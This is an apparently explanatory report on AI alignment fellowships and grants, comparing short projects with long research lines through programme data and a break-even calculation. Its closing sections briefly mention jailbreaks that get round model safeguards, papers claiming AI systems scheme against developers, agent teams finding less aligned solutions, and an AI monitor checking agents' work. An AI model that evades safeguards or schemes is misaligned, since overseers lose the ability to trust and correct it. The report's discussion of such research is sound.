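Alignment research has a reputation for short projects run by small teams, and its training programmes fit that description. They usually give newcomers an experienced mentor for two to four months, and most projects have one to five people. But AI companies, non-profits and government institutes also employ permanent staff to do alignment research, and many people who join a short programme carry on afterwards. Whether short projects dominate therefore depends on the measure used, such as the number of projects, people or papers, or the amount of money.

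### The main programmes

MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) matches early-career researchers with mentors from AI companies and non-profits. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, the current cohort works for ten weeks, normally on one project each. Anthropic runs a four-month fellowship in which fellows choose from projects that its own researchers propose. At LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research), teams of three or four have 13 weeks to choose a question and write a paper. In ERA's ten-week Cambridge fellowship, described in *About the Fellowship*, each fellow pursues their own research agenda with a mentor. PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) recruits mostly people with PhDs from fields such as neuroscience and mathematics. Its 2024 fellowship had twelve fellows, each with a separate project.

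Two other programmes are part-time and online. Mentees at SPAR (the Supervised Program for Alignment Research) work between 5 and 20 hours a week, according to SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*. For autumn 2025, SPAR expected over 200 mentees on over 80 projects, or about 2.5 per project. For its *11th edition*, AI Safety Camp expected each team member to work ten hours a week. One project at the 2025 camp had five members.

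| Programme | Length | People on a project | Pay | Extension | Latest or next cohort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 10 weeks, full time | Usually one, plus mentors | MATS pays $5,000 a month, plus housing and meals | Funded, 6–12 months | September–December 2026 |
| SPAR | 3 months, part time | About 2.5 mentees, plus a mentor | Unpaid in 2025, according to SPAR | Optional | February–May 2026 |
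| AI Safety Camp | 3 months, part time | A team with a project lead | Stipends only if donations allow | None advertised | January–April 2026 |
| LASR Labs | 13 weeks, full time | 3–4, plus a supervisor | £15,000 | None advertised | January–April 2027 |
| ERA | 10 weeks | Usually one, plus a mentor | £10,000 | ERA funds some fellows for six months or more | January–March 2027 |
| PIBBSS | 3 months in 2024; 6 weeks for the 2026 residency | One in 2024, plus a mentor | PIBBSS offered $6,000–15,000 for the residency | Separate affiliate programme | January–February 2026 |
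| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months, full time | Varies, with Anthropic mentors | $3,850 a week | None advertised | January 2027 |

The Anthropic stipend comes from the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*, a listing for students.

Not all of this work is alignment research. More than 30 of SPAR's projects in autumn 2025 concerned AI policy, and one AI Safety Camp project set out to start a YouTube channel. MATS now has a biosecurity track. USC Viterbi's *Apply today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists AI safety as one of five Anthropic tracks. Totals for these programmes therefore overstate the number of short alignment projects.

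### Counting projects and counting hours

Many alignment research projects are short. SPAR had 18 projects in an early wave and offered more than 130 in spring 2026. AI Safety Camp had another 27 at about the same time. AI companies don't publish comparable lists, so nobody can calculate what share of the field's projects are short. But a company team of ten working on two long projects adds only two to the count, so short projects could easily be the majority.

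If SPAR's spring 2026 projects had 2.5 mentees each, as in autumn 2025, there were about 325 mentees in total. Working 5–20 hours a week for 13 weeks, they would do between 10 and 41 person-years of work, where a person-year is 52 weeks of 40 hours.

When MATS was recruiting for its ninth cohort, it reported that 75 of the 98 researchers in the previous cohort were continuing into a six-month extension. If everyone worked full time and the main programme lasted 12 weeks, the cohort would do about 23 person-years of work in the main programme and 38 in the extension. Together, that would be more work than SPAR's largest round, with less than a third as many people. Most of it would take place in the extension, which MATS similarly estimates accounts for about 60% of its fellows' time.

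MATS has also lengthened its extension, from four months in 2024 to between six and twelve now. A fellow who does both phases spends about 8 to 14 months at MATS. If they work on the same question throughout, that is too long to count as a short project. Anthropic, by contrast, planned its pilot as six months for 10–15 fellows but now takes far more people for four months each.

### Short projects within longer research lines

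A short project can belong to a long line of research. MATS groups its fellows into streams, each led by mentors with their own research agenda. The Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit that takes MATS fellows, expects most of them to work on several projects chosen to suit its goals. When a fellow leaves, the mentor still knows what the fellow tried and can give the next step to someone else. A mentor who expects to reuse the work also has a reason to insist on clear code and notes, even if the fellow does not.

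Fellows who bring their own questions have less of this protection. If a PIBBSS fellow returns to neuroscience, the mentor may have no plans to continue the project. PIBBSS started its affiliate programme in 2024 to support longer research. After that year's fellowship, it said it needed to give former fellows more structured support.

Programme records can also make one research line look like several projects. SPAR says that teams often keep working together after the three months, and that a continuing team can use a later round to find new members. A team that did this four times would appear as four short projects. Records can also make separate research lines look like one, because a person who gets an extension may use it to start on a different question. The programmes report how many people continue, but not how many research questions continue.

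A MATS retrospective on its 2024 extension describes a group of new scholars who set out to build on an earlier scholar's work without knowing that scholar. MATS estimates that an early introduction could have saved them several weeks of a ten-week programme. Evidently, they couldn't get everything they needed from what the earlier scholar had left behind. MATS thinks that a research manager can make such introductions among their own projects, but that doing so across whole cohorts is difficult.

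### What happened after the 2024 extension

The same retrospective gives the most detailed account of what people did after one of these programmes. Fifty scholars applied to stay on from April to July 2024, and 36 stayed. Almost all of them wanted more time for research they had already begun. They felt that the ten weeks of the main programme had been enough to build momentum but left them far from publishable results. The scholars who didn't apply may have felt differently.

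About 75% of the extension scholars published a paper, forum post or codebase. MATS gives two conflicting figures for the share who had a paper accepted at a conference: 57% of those who published (about 43% of all the scholars) and 57% of the whole cohort.

About five months after the extension, 18 of the 36 scholars answered a follow-up survey. Of these, 11 (61%) were working full time on AI safety, four (22%) were doing some safety-related work, and three (17%) were not working on it. The share of all 36 scholars working full time on safety could be anywhere from 31%, if none of those who didn't reply were doing so, to 81%, if all of them were. MATS acknowledges that those who replied may not represent the rest.

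A third of respondents were doing independent research, and many scholars considering this path worried about its stability. An independent researcher with only one grant is as exposed to a funding gap as a laboratory with a single R01. Another 22% were doing PhDs, which offer several years on one subject, though not necessarily the subject of the MATS project. Three people were unemployed. Most scholars had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned this and succeeded.

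### Newer figures on publications and jobs

More recent figures are less detailed. MATS says that roughly 80% of recent applicants for the extension got one, and that about 75% of all fellows continue. Anthropic has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025. Over 65% have published work from the fellowship, and over 35% of those in past cohorts went on to join the company. In one earlier cohort, more than 80% produced papers. The overall figure may be lower only because recent fellows have had less time to publish.

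LASR Labs says that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, and that many have continued working with their supervisors. It also reports that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepted half of the papers from its spring 2025 cohort. Acceptance is a better sign of quality than a count of papers, because the reviewers had no stake in the programme. But it doesn't show whether later research builds on a paper, because it comes before anybody has had much chance to do so.

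All these figures come from the organisations that run the programmes, mostly in advertisements for new applicants, and none has a comparison group. The programmes choose people who already want to work on AI safety and have shown some ability, so many participants might have entered the field anyway. The Anthropic figure also reflects the company's own hiring decisions. It shows that the fellowship is a common route into Anthropic, but not how many of those people would have found another route.

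A regression discontinuity design could help, because MATS bases its extension decisions partly on a double-blind review of fellows' work. But only 14 people were not given an extension in spring 2024, too few for a useful comparison. Researchers would have to combine several cohorts and follow everyone in them, including people who left the field.

Even a convincing estimate of this kind would describe people's careers rather than their lines of research. Suppose ten fellows each study a different question, and nine then take jobs in AI safety where their employers give them new questions. The programme could report that 90% of its alumni had stayed in the field even if all but one of the original lines of research had ended. A line of research could also continue after a fellow left for a software company, if the mentor's team developed the result further.

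### Permanent teams and larger grants

Outside the training programmes, much alignment work happens in organisations meant to last. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that AI companies and non-profits increasingly do the safety research that universities might once have done, because they have more resources and can move faster. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, employs former LASR participants and provides some of LASR's supervisors. These organisations can keep people on one question for years, though the companies and institutes publish little about how often this happens. Some theoretical questions probably have fewer than ten people in the world working on them full time.

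Funding is heavily weighted towards these organisations. AI Safety Camp told donors that $40,000 would pay for an edition with 25 projects, or $1,600 each. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, gave Generality Labs $4.4 million in seed funding when it became an independent AI safety organisation in July 2026. At the camp's rate, that would pay for 2,750 projects. The camp is cheap mainly because most of its participants are unpaid, so this comparison is weak evidence of the value of either.

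Short projects can be expensive. At current rates, a four-month Anthropic fellowship costs about $67,000 for the stipend and $60,000 for computing, or $127,000 in total, not counting the mentor's time. Two hundred such fellowships would cost about $25 million.

Coefficient Giving had committed more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to powerful AI, according to Transformer, which gets most of its own funding from Coefficient Giving. The total includes grants to universities, individual researchers and non-profits, and covers more than alignment. It can't be divided into short and long projects, because a grant to an organisation may last for years and still pay for a series of three-month fellowships. It also leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, which may be more.

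### Why papers are a poor guide

A count of papers could show how much of the field's published work comes from short projects, but MATS doesn't say how many of its preprints began in the short phase and how many in the extension. It says that in its first three and a half years its researchers co-authored over 115 preprints, which had over 5,200 citations and an h-index of 32, meaning that at least 32 of them had 32 or more citations each. The preprints clearly attracted attention, with an average of about 45 citations, but MATS doesn't say how many of the citing papers used the results and how many only mentioned them.

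Author lists don't solve this problem. A project with one fellow may produce a paper whose authors are the fellow, two mentors and several colleagues who helped, while an eight-author company paper may come from a quick collaboration. The citation studies measure team size by counting authors, so by their measure a field of one-person fellowships could have fairly large teams.

There seems to be no bibliometric study of alignment, comparable to those of physics or biomedicine, that covers how long authors stay in the field, how often the same people work together and whose work they cite. Such a study would be hard to do with the usual databases. Transformer describes researchers who publish mainly as preprints or on the discussion forum LessWrong because conferences take months. In 2023 the AI professor David Krueger wrote that one reason researchers outside universities had given him for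 avoiding mainstream conferences and journals was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Citation data would miss the knowledge that such colleagues pass directly to each other.

Internal review is another reason the record of company research is incomplete. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff reviewed papers before release, and that this affected which projects people were willing to take on. A count of published papers would therefore give too much weight to training programmes, which encourage everyone to publish, and too little to companies.

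Transformer's interviews also suggest that alignment researchers know one another well but don't always know the wider literature. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour, tend to rediscover existing methods. Other critics say a small, overlapping set of authors writes most of the papers claiming that AI systems scheme against their developers. If so, agreement among those papers is weaker evidence than it looks, for the same reason that drug and gene claims from overlapping groups replicated less well. Nobody has counted how often either problem occurs.

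### What nobody seems to have measured

The most important missing figure is the share of short alignment projects that anyone later builds on. Anthropic gives examples from its fellowship. One fellow developed a way to use just a few example attacks to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), and Anthropic made it a key part of the safeguards on its more capable models. Other fellows released tools for tracing the steps a model takes to reach an answer, which outside researchers can use on other models. These examples show that four months can be enough to produce something useful, but Anthropic chose them from the work of more than 200 fellows, so they don't show how often this happens.

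The programmes also don't report:

- how many projects their teams abandoned, and whether they left usable notes or code
- how much of a short project goes on learning tools and earlier work
- how often a research line stops because its only researcher has left
- how the same question would have fared with one team for a year instead of several teams for three months

The first three would be fairly easy to record. An organiser could list every project in a cohort at the start, so that those that never produce a paper are included, and ask the participants and mentors two years later who had used the work and for what. The organiser would also need to separate use by the original mentor from use by people outside the group, because only the latter shows that outsiders could build on the work.

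## What the findings imply for short alignment projects

A funder choosing between many short alignment projects and a few long ones has to rely mostly on evidence from other fields, and some of those findings apply to alignment much better than others.

### Obstacles to applying the evidence

The biggest obstacle is time, because Wu and colleagues found that disruptive work is slow to win recognition. According to Transformer, many people in AI safety believe that superintelligent AI will dramatically disrupt or destroy humanity within a decade. If they are right, work that takes decades to be noticed will come too late. But they may be wrong, and then a field that funds only quick results may neglect work it needs. A funder who is unsure therefore has a reason to fund both quick projects and slower ones.

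The citation evidence is also weakest in the fields closest to alignment. Computer science was an exception to the original finding, perhaps because the data left out conference papers. The same databases probably cover alignment's preprints and forum posts even less well.

The grant studies compare periods of years, and most of the scientists in them were already trained. A three-month alignment fellowship is partly training. A fellow whose idea fails may still learn enough to do better next time, and a count of papers or citations would not capture that learning.

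### How well each finding transfers

The findings on team size offer almost no guidance for short alignment projects. The average differences are small, their direction depends on the method, and none of them concerns project length. Small teams with public funding, probably the closest match to a funded fellowship, were no more disruptive than large ones.

The surveys and comparisons of grant length also transfer poorly to alignment research, but the theory behind them transfers well if one allows for how quickly each kind of work produces results. Testing a defence against jailbreaks may produce a result by the next morning, while looking for a theory of how neural networks acquire goals may take years to produce one. The theory's point about renewal also applies to programmes that extend fellowships only for fellows who already have publishable results.

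Funding gaps probably affect independent alignment researchers with a single grant at least as much as they affect biomedical trainees, but the harm to the field is less certain. A researcher whose money runs out may take an alignment job at an AI company but stop working on their original question.

The evidence on inventors whose partners died applies only in part to short alignment projects. Inventors lost more when they had worked with the partner for longer, so two fellows who part after three months lose little. But a short project also denies them the chance to build up shared skill. The evidence from career records applies only weakly, because it follows people rather than lines of research.

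Tacit knowledge matters in alignment, though probably less than in laboratory biology. Ryan Kidd of MATS writes that producing a researcher takes a long time and often requires apprenticeship, including the transfer of "illegible" knowledge. Raff's attempts to reproduce machine learning papers also suggest that tacit knowledge matters.

The findings on access to materials apply fairly well to alignment projects, and they are easy to act on when the materials are code and datasets. But the average alignment project would probably gain less than the cell lines did, because specialists had selected those cell lines.

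The argument for independent checks transfers best to alignment research because it follows from probability and would hold in any field where groups that share methods can make the same mistakes.

### The case for many short projects

Short projects fit James Evans's advice to back many small and largely disconnected efforts, which he calls "optimizing failure" in the University of Chicago press release. John Walsh, a sociologist of science and technology, told The Conversation that taking risks in small teams makes sense because a failure wastes less money and threatens fewer careers. Short projects reduce the waste further, since one person who drops a bad idea after three months has spent a quarter of a researcher-year on it.

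AI also changes quickly. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. He was explaining why conferences are too slow, but the same concern applies to projects. Few people may still be using a model by the end of a three-year study of its behaviour. This supports short experiments more than short research lines, because a team can keep its question and switch to a newer model.

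In *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns*, Kidd says that since summer 2022 MATS has tried to "parallelize" AI safety research as much as is prudent, given the available mentors and talent. He says more careful serial research, in which each step waits for the previous one, would seem prudent if powerful AI were further away. His case for running many projects at once therefore depends partly on a forecast of when powerful AI will arrive.

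The projects also bring people into the field. MATS says about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security and around 10% have co-founded organisations or research teams, though some would have done so anyway. A newcomer and a mentor can also find out in three months whether they work well together, before either commits to several years.

Short projects are well suited to checking other people's results. Repeating an experiment on a new model may take only a few months, and a group that had no part in the original work is less likely to make the same errors. But a large number of projects doesn't guarantee independence or a wide search. Kidd, in *Why I funded PIBBSS*, says that MATS selects scholars to fit its mentors' preferences, not for their original research ideas. If 48 fellows work for a dozen mentors who all know one another, their projects are not the disconnected efforts Evans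 has in mind.

### The case for longer projects

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, makes the best-known argument on the other side in *A note about differential technological development*. He supposes that alignment needs 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into separate five-year pieces that people work on at the same time. The other 100 fall into four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. If AI that matches human abilities is 26 years away, anything that brings it two years closer leaves too little time for these four pieces, even if all the other work gets done.

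Soares was criticising alignment research that speeds up AI, and his numbers are only illustrative. Still, short projects may be limited in what they can do, because even the parallel work in his example comes in five-year pieces. His rule of thumb is that many people can observe the behaviour of current systems in parallel, while work that needs a new theory has to be done in sequence. One reader objected that Soares's examples came from mathematics and theory, whereas engineers can often divide their work. Another replied that alignment is not yet a well-specified engineering problem. Both could be right about different parts of the field, in which case three-month projects suit tests of existing models much better than they suit theory.

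Kidd, who helps run MATS, one of the main short programmes, accepts part of this argument. He thinks people who open new research directions would ideally train for 12 to 24 months, and that MATS was far from ideal for them, even with its optional extension.

John Wentworth, in *The Field of AI Alignment*, argues that short programmes and grants also push people towards easy problems. He imagines two newcomers who each spend a few months on a question. One picks a hard one, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for technical governance. The other picks an easier one, produces small but tangible results, and keeps his funding. If this happened across a field, most people would end up working on easy questions, whether or not those were the important ones.

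The mechanism is plausible, but Wentworth gives no figures for how often it happens. A later reviewer of the post replied that much of what Wentworth criticises is a sensible preference for problems that people can make progress on, and that he was wrong about the technical background of MATS scholars. A three-year grant would produce the same effect if the funder judged it on results from the first three months. Wentworth proposes recruiting people with more technical training, not longer projects.

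Short projects also require each new team to spend time and effort getting started again. When a project ends just as it becomes promising, somebody has to choose to continue it, and the person best able to do so may have taken another job.

### Forty-eight short projects or four long ones

The value of short projects depends heavily on whether anyone continues the work. Suppose a funder can pay for twelve researcher-years, enough for either 48 three-month projects or four three-year research lines, with one person on each. If each short project has a 10% chance of finding a lead worth pursuing and each long line has a 50% chance of success, then on average the short projects would find 4.8 leads and the long lines would produce two successes.

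A lead is not yet a success. Let *p* be the chance that a short project finds a lead, *q* the chance that a long line succeeds, and *f* the share of leads that somebody follows to success. The short projects produce more successes on average when

48 × p × f > 4 × q, or f > q / (12p)

With the numbers above, *f* must exceed 0.5 / 1.2, or about 42%. All these probabilities are invented, and the answer is sensitive to them. The table gives the share of leads that must end in success for the short projects to break even.

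| Chance that a short project finds a lead | If long lines succeed 25% of the time | If they succeed 50% of the time | If they succeed 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 42% | 83% | Impossible |
| 10% | 21% | 42% | 63% |
| 20% | 10% | 21% | 31% |

Time lost to restarting raises the break-even share. Suppose the researcher has to spend one of the three months learning the tools, and the chance of finding a lead falls in proportion, from 10% to 6.7%. The break-even share then rises from 42% to about 61%, even if each long line also loses a month.

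So far the follow-up has been free, which favours the short projects. Each success from a long line costs six researcher-years (three years divided by 0.5). Each lead costs 2.5 researcher-years of searching (a quarter of a year divided by 0.1). If following up a lead takes *c* researcher-years and works with probability *s*, and somebody follows up every lead, each success costs (2.5 + c) / s. The short projects are then cheaper when

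s > (2.5 + c) / 6

If a follow-up takes one year, the twelve researcher-years are enough for about 34 short projects and the three or four follow-ups they lead to, and more than 58% of those follow-ups have to succeed. If a follow-up takes two years, the required success rate is 75%. If it takes more than three and a half years, the short projects cannot do better even if every follow-up succeeds.

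The required success rate also depends on who does the follow-up. If the person who found the lead needs a year, but a newcomer who has to catch up needs eighteen months, the newcomer has to succeed 67% of the time instead of 58%. Neglected leads raise the required rate even more. If half of all leads are never pursued, the funder pays for five years of searching for each one that is, and every one-year follow-up would have to succeed just to match the long lines.

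Running more projects doesn't necessarily reduce the risk of complete failure. At the original break-even point, if follow-up requires no resources, both plans average two successes. The chance of no successes is about 13% for the short projects and 6% for the long lines. But the short projects have about a 5% chance of five or more successes, while the four long lines can produce at most four. These figures assume that projects succeed or fail independently, so shared mistakes would make complete failure more likely under either plan.

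A deadline can reverse the comparison. If only results from the next eighteen months will matter, three-year lines will help only if they produce something useful along the way, while a three-month project and a one-year follow-up would finish in fifteen months. But finishing all 48 short projects in three months would take 48 researchers and enough mentors to supervise them. Four researchers would need three years, the same time as the long lines.

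Long funding can also be more flexible than the calculation suggests. A researcher with three years of funding can try several questions and then concentrate on the best one, the pattern that preceded many scientists' most successful periods. A funder could get a similar result from short projects by reserving money for follow-ups before the projects begin.

### AI agents as research labour

All these numbers could change if AI agents do much of the work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested agents on ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. For each problem, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to improve a small AI model's scores on safety benchmarks by proposing ways to retrain it. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on larger models.

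On the seven problems for which human researchers submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150 an hour. But the researchers had up to eight hours and could not test or revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. The comparison shows that agents can search cheaply when a benchmark can score their attempts, but not that they have better ideas.

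Agents did much worse on open-ended questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave them the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model fees for each. The agents completed all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both resulting papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

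More time would probably not have helped. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both runs ended with more than half the money for model fees unspent, and neither agent started over after repeated bad reviews from AI reviewers. A run with a different model and software had many of the same faults. Two questions are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, which may do better.

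If both results hold up, agents would reduce the researcher time needed for some kinds of project more than for others. Halving the time for every kind would leave the break-even figures unchanged. But if agents cut the follow-up of a measurable lead from one researcher-year to three months, while long lines of research on open-ended questions took as much time as before, the required success rate for follow-ups would fall from 58% to 46%. This would strengthen the case for short projects that end with a clear test, but do little for short projects that end with a half-formed theory.

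Agents also make team size harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues' paper has three authors, so a citation study would count it as the work of a small team, although their agents produced 1,601 methods. The usual explanations for small teams' originality, such as having fewer careers at stake, don't obviously apply to agents. Many agents running on one model also don't provide the variety of a large human team. In this paper, 98% of the agents' methods for sycophancy used the same basic approach.

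Someone also has to divide the work and combine the results. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that how well this can be done could limit research once labour becomes plentiful. Larger groups of agents may bring other risks. Anthropic reports that teams of AI agents found more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did.

The experiment by Chen and colleagues also bears on how much know-how people can write down. Each agent began every attempt in a fresh session, with a memory file of what it had already tried. It could also read a survey of the literature and a forum where all five agents posted results and code. Before each attempt, it had to write a short paper describing the method. An AI monitor compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if the paper left out a detail needed to reproduce it. Many of the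 cancer papers lacked details of this kind.

The records appeared to help. For sycophancy, the agents achieved 23.3% of the possible improvement with the forum and 17.1% without it. In a separate comparison, they achieved 29.4% with the literature survey and 20.7% without it. But each figure comes from a single run, and the 23.3% and 29.4% starting figures differ by about as much as the forum's apparent effect, so chance could explain much of the apparent benefit.

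Written records might therefore preserve most of the know-how for well-defined tasks, particularly if another agent checks them before the project ends. A short project could then leave its successors a tested procedure with little extra work. The open-ended runs are less encouraging. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study wrote a script to reproduce all their results, but left it in a sprawling set of folders. They also stopped following some of their written instructions as the days went on. They mainly lacked judgement about which evidence would answer the question and when to give up on an approach, which may be the hardest kind of knowledge to write down.

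Agents could also make independent checks more important. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that automated alignment research could contain systematic errors that both humans and agents miss, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Fifty agents running on the same model could all make the same mistake, so their agreement would be weak evidence that a result is right. A three-month project by people using different methods and a different model could be a better test of the result than another year of work by the original group.
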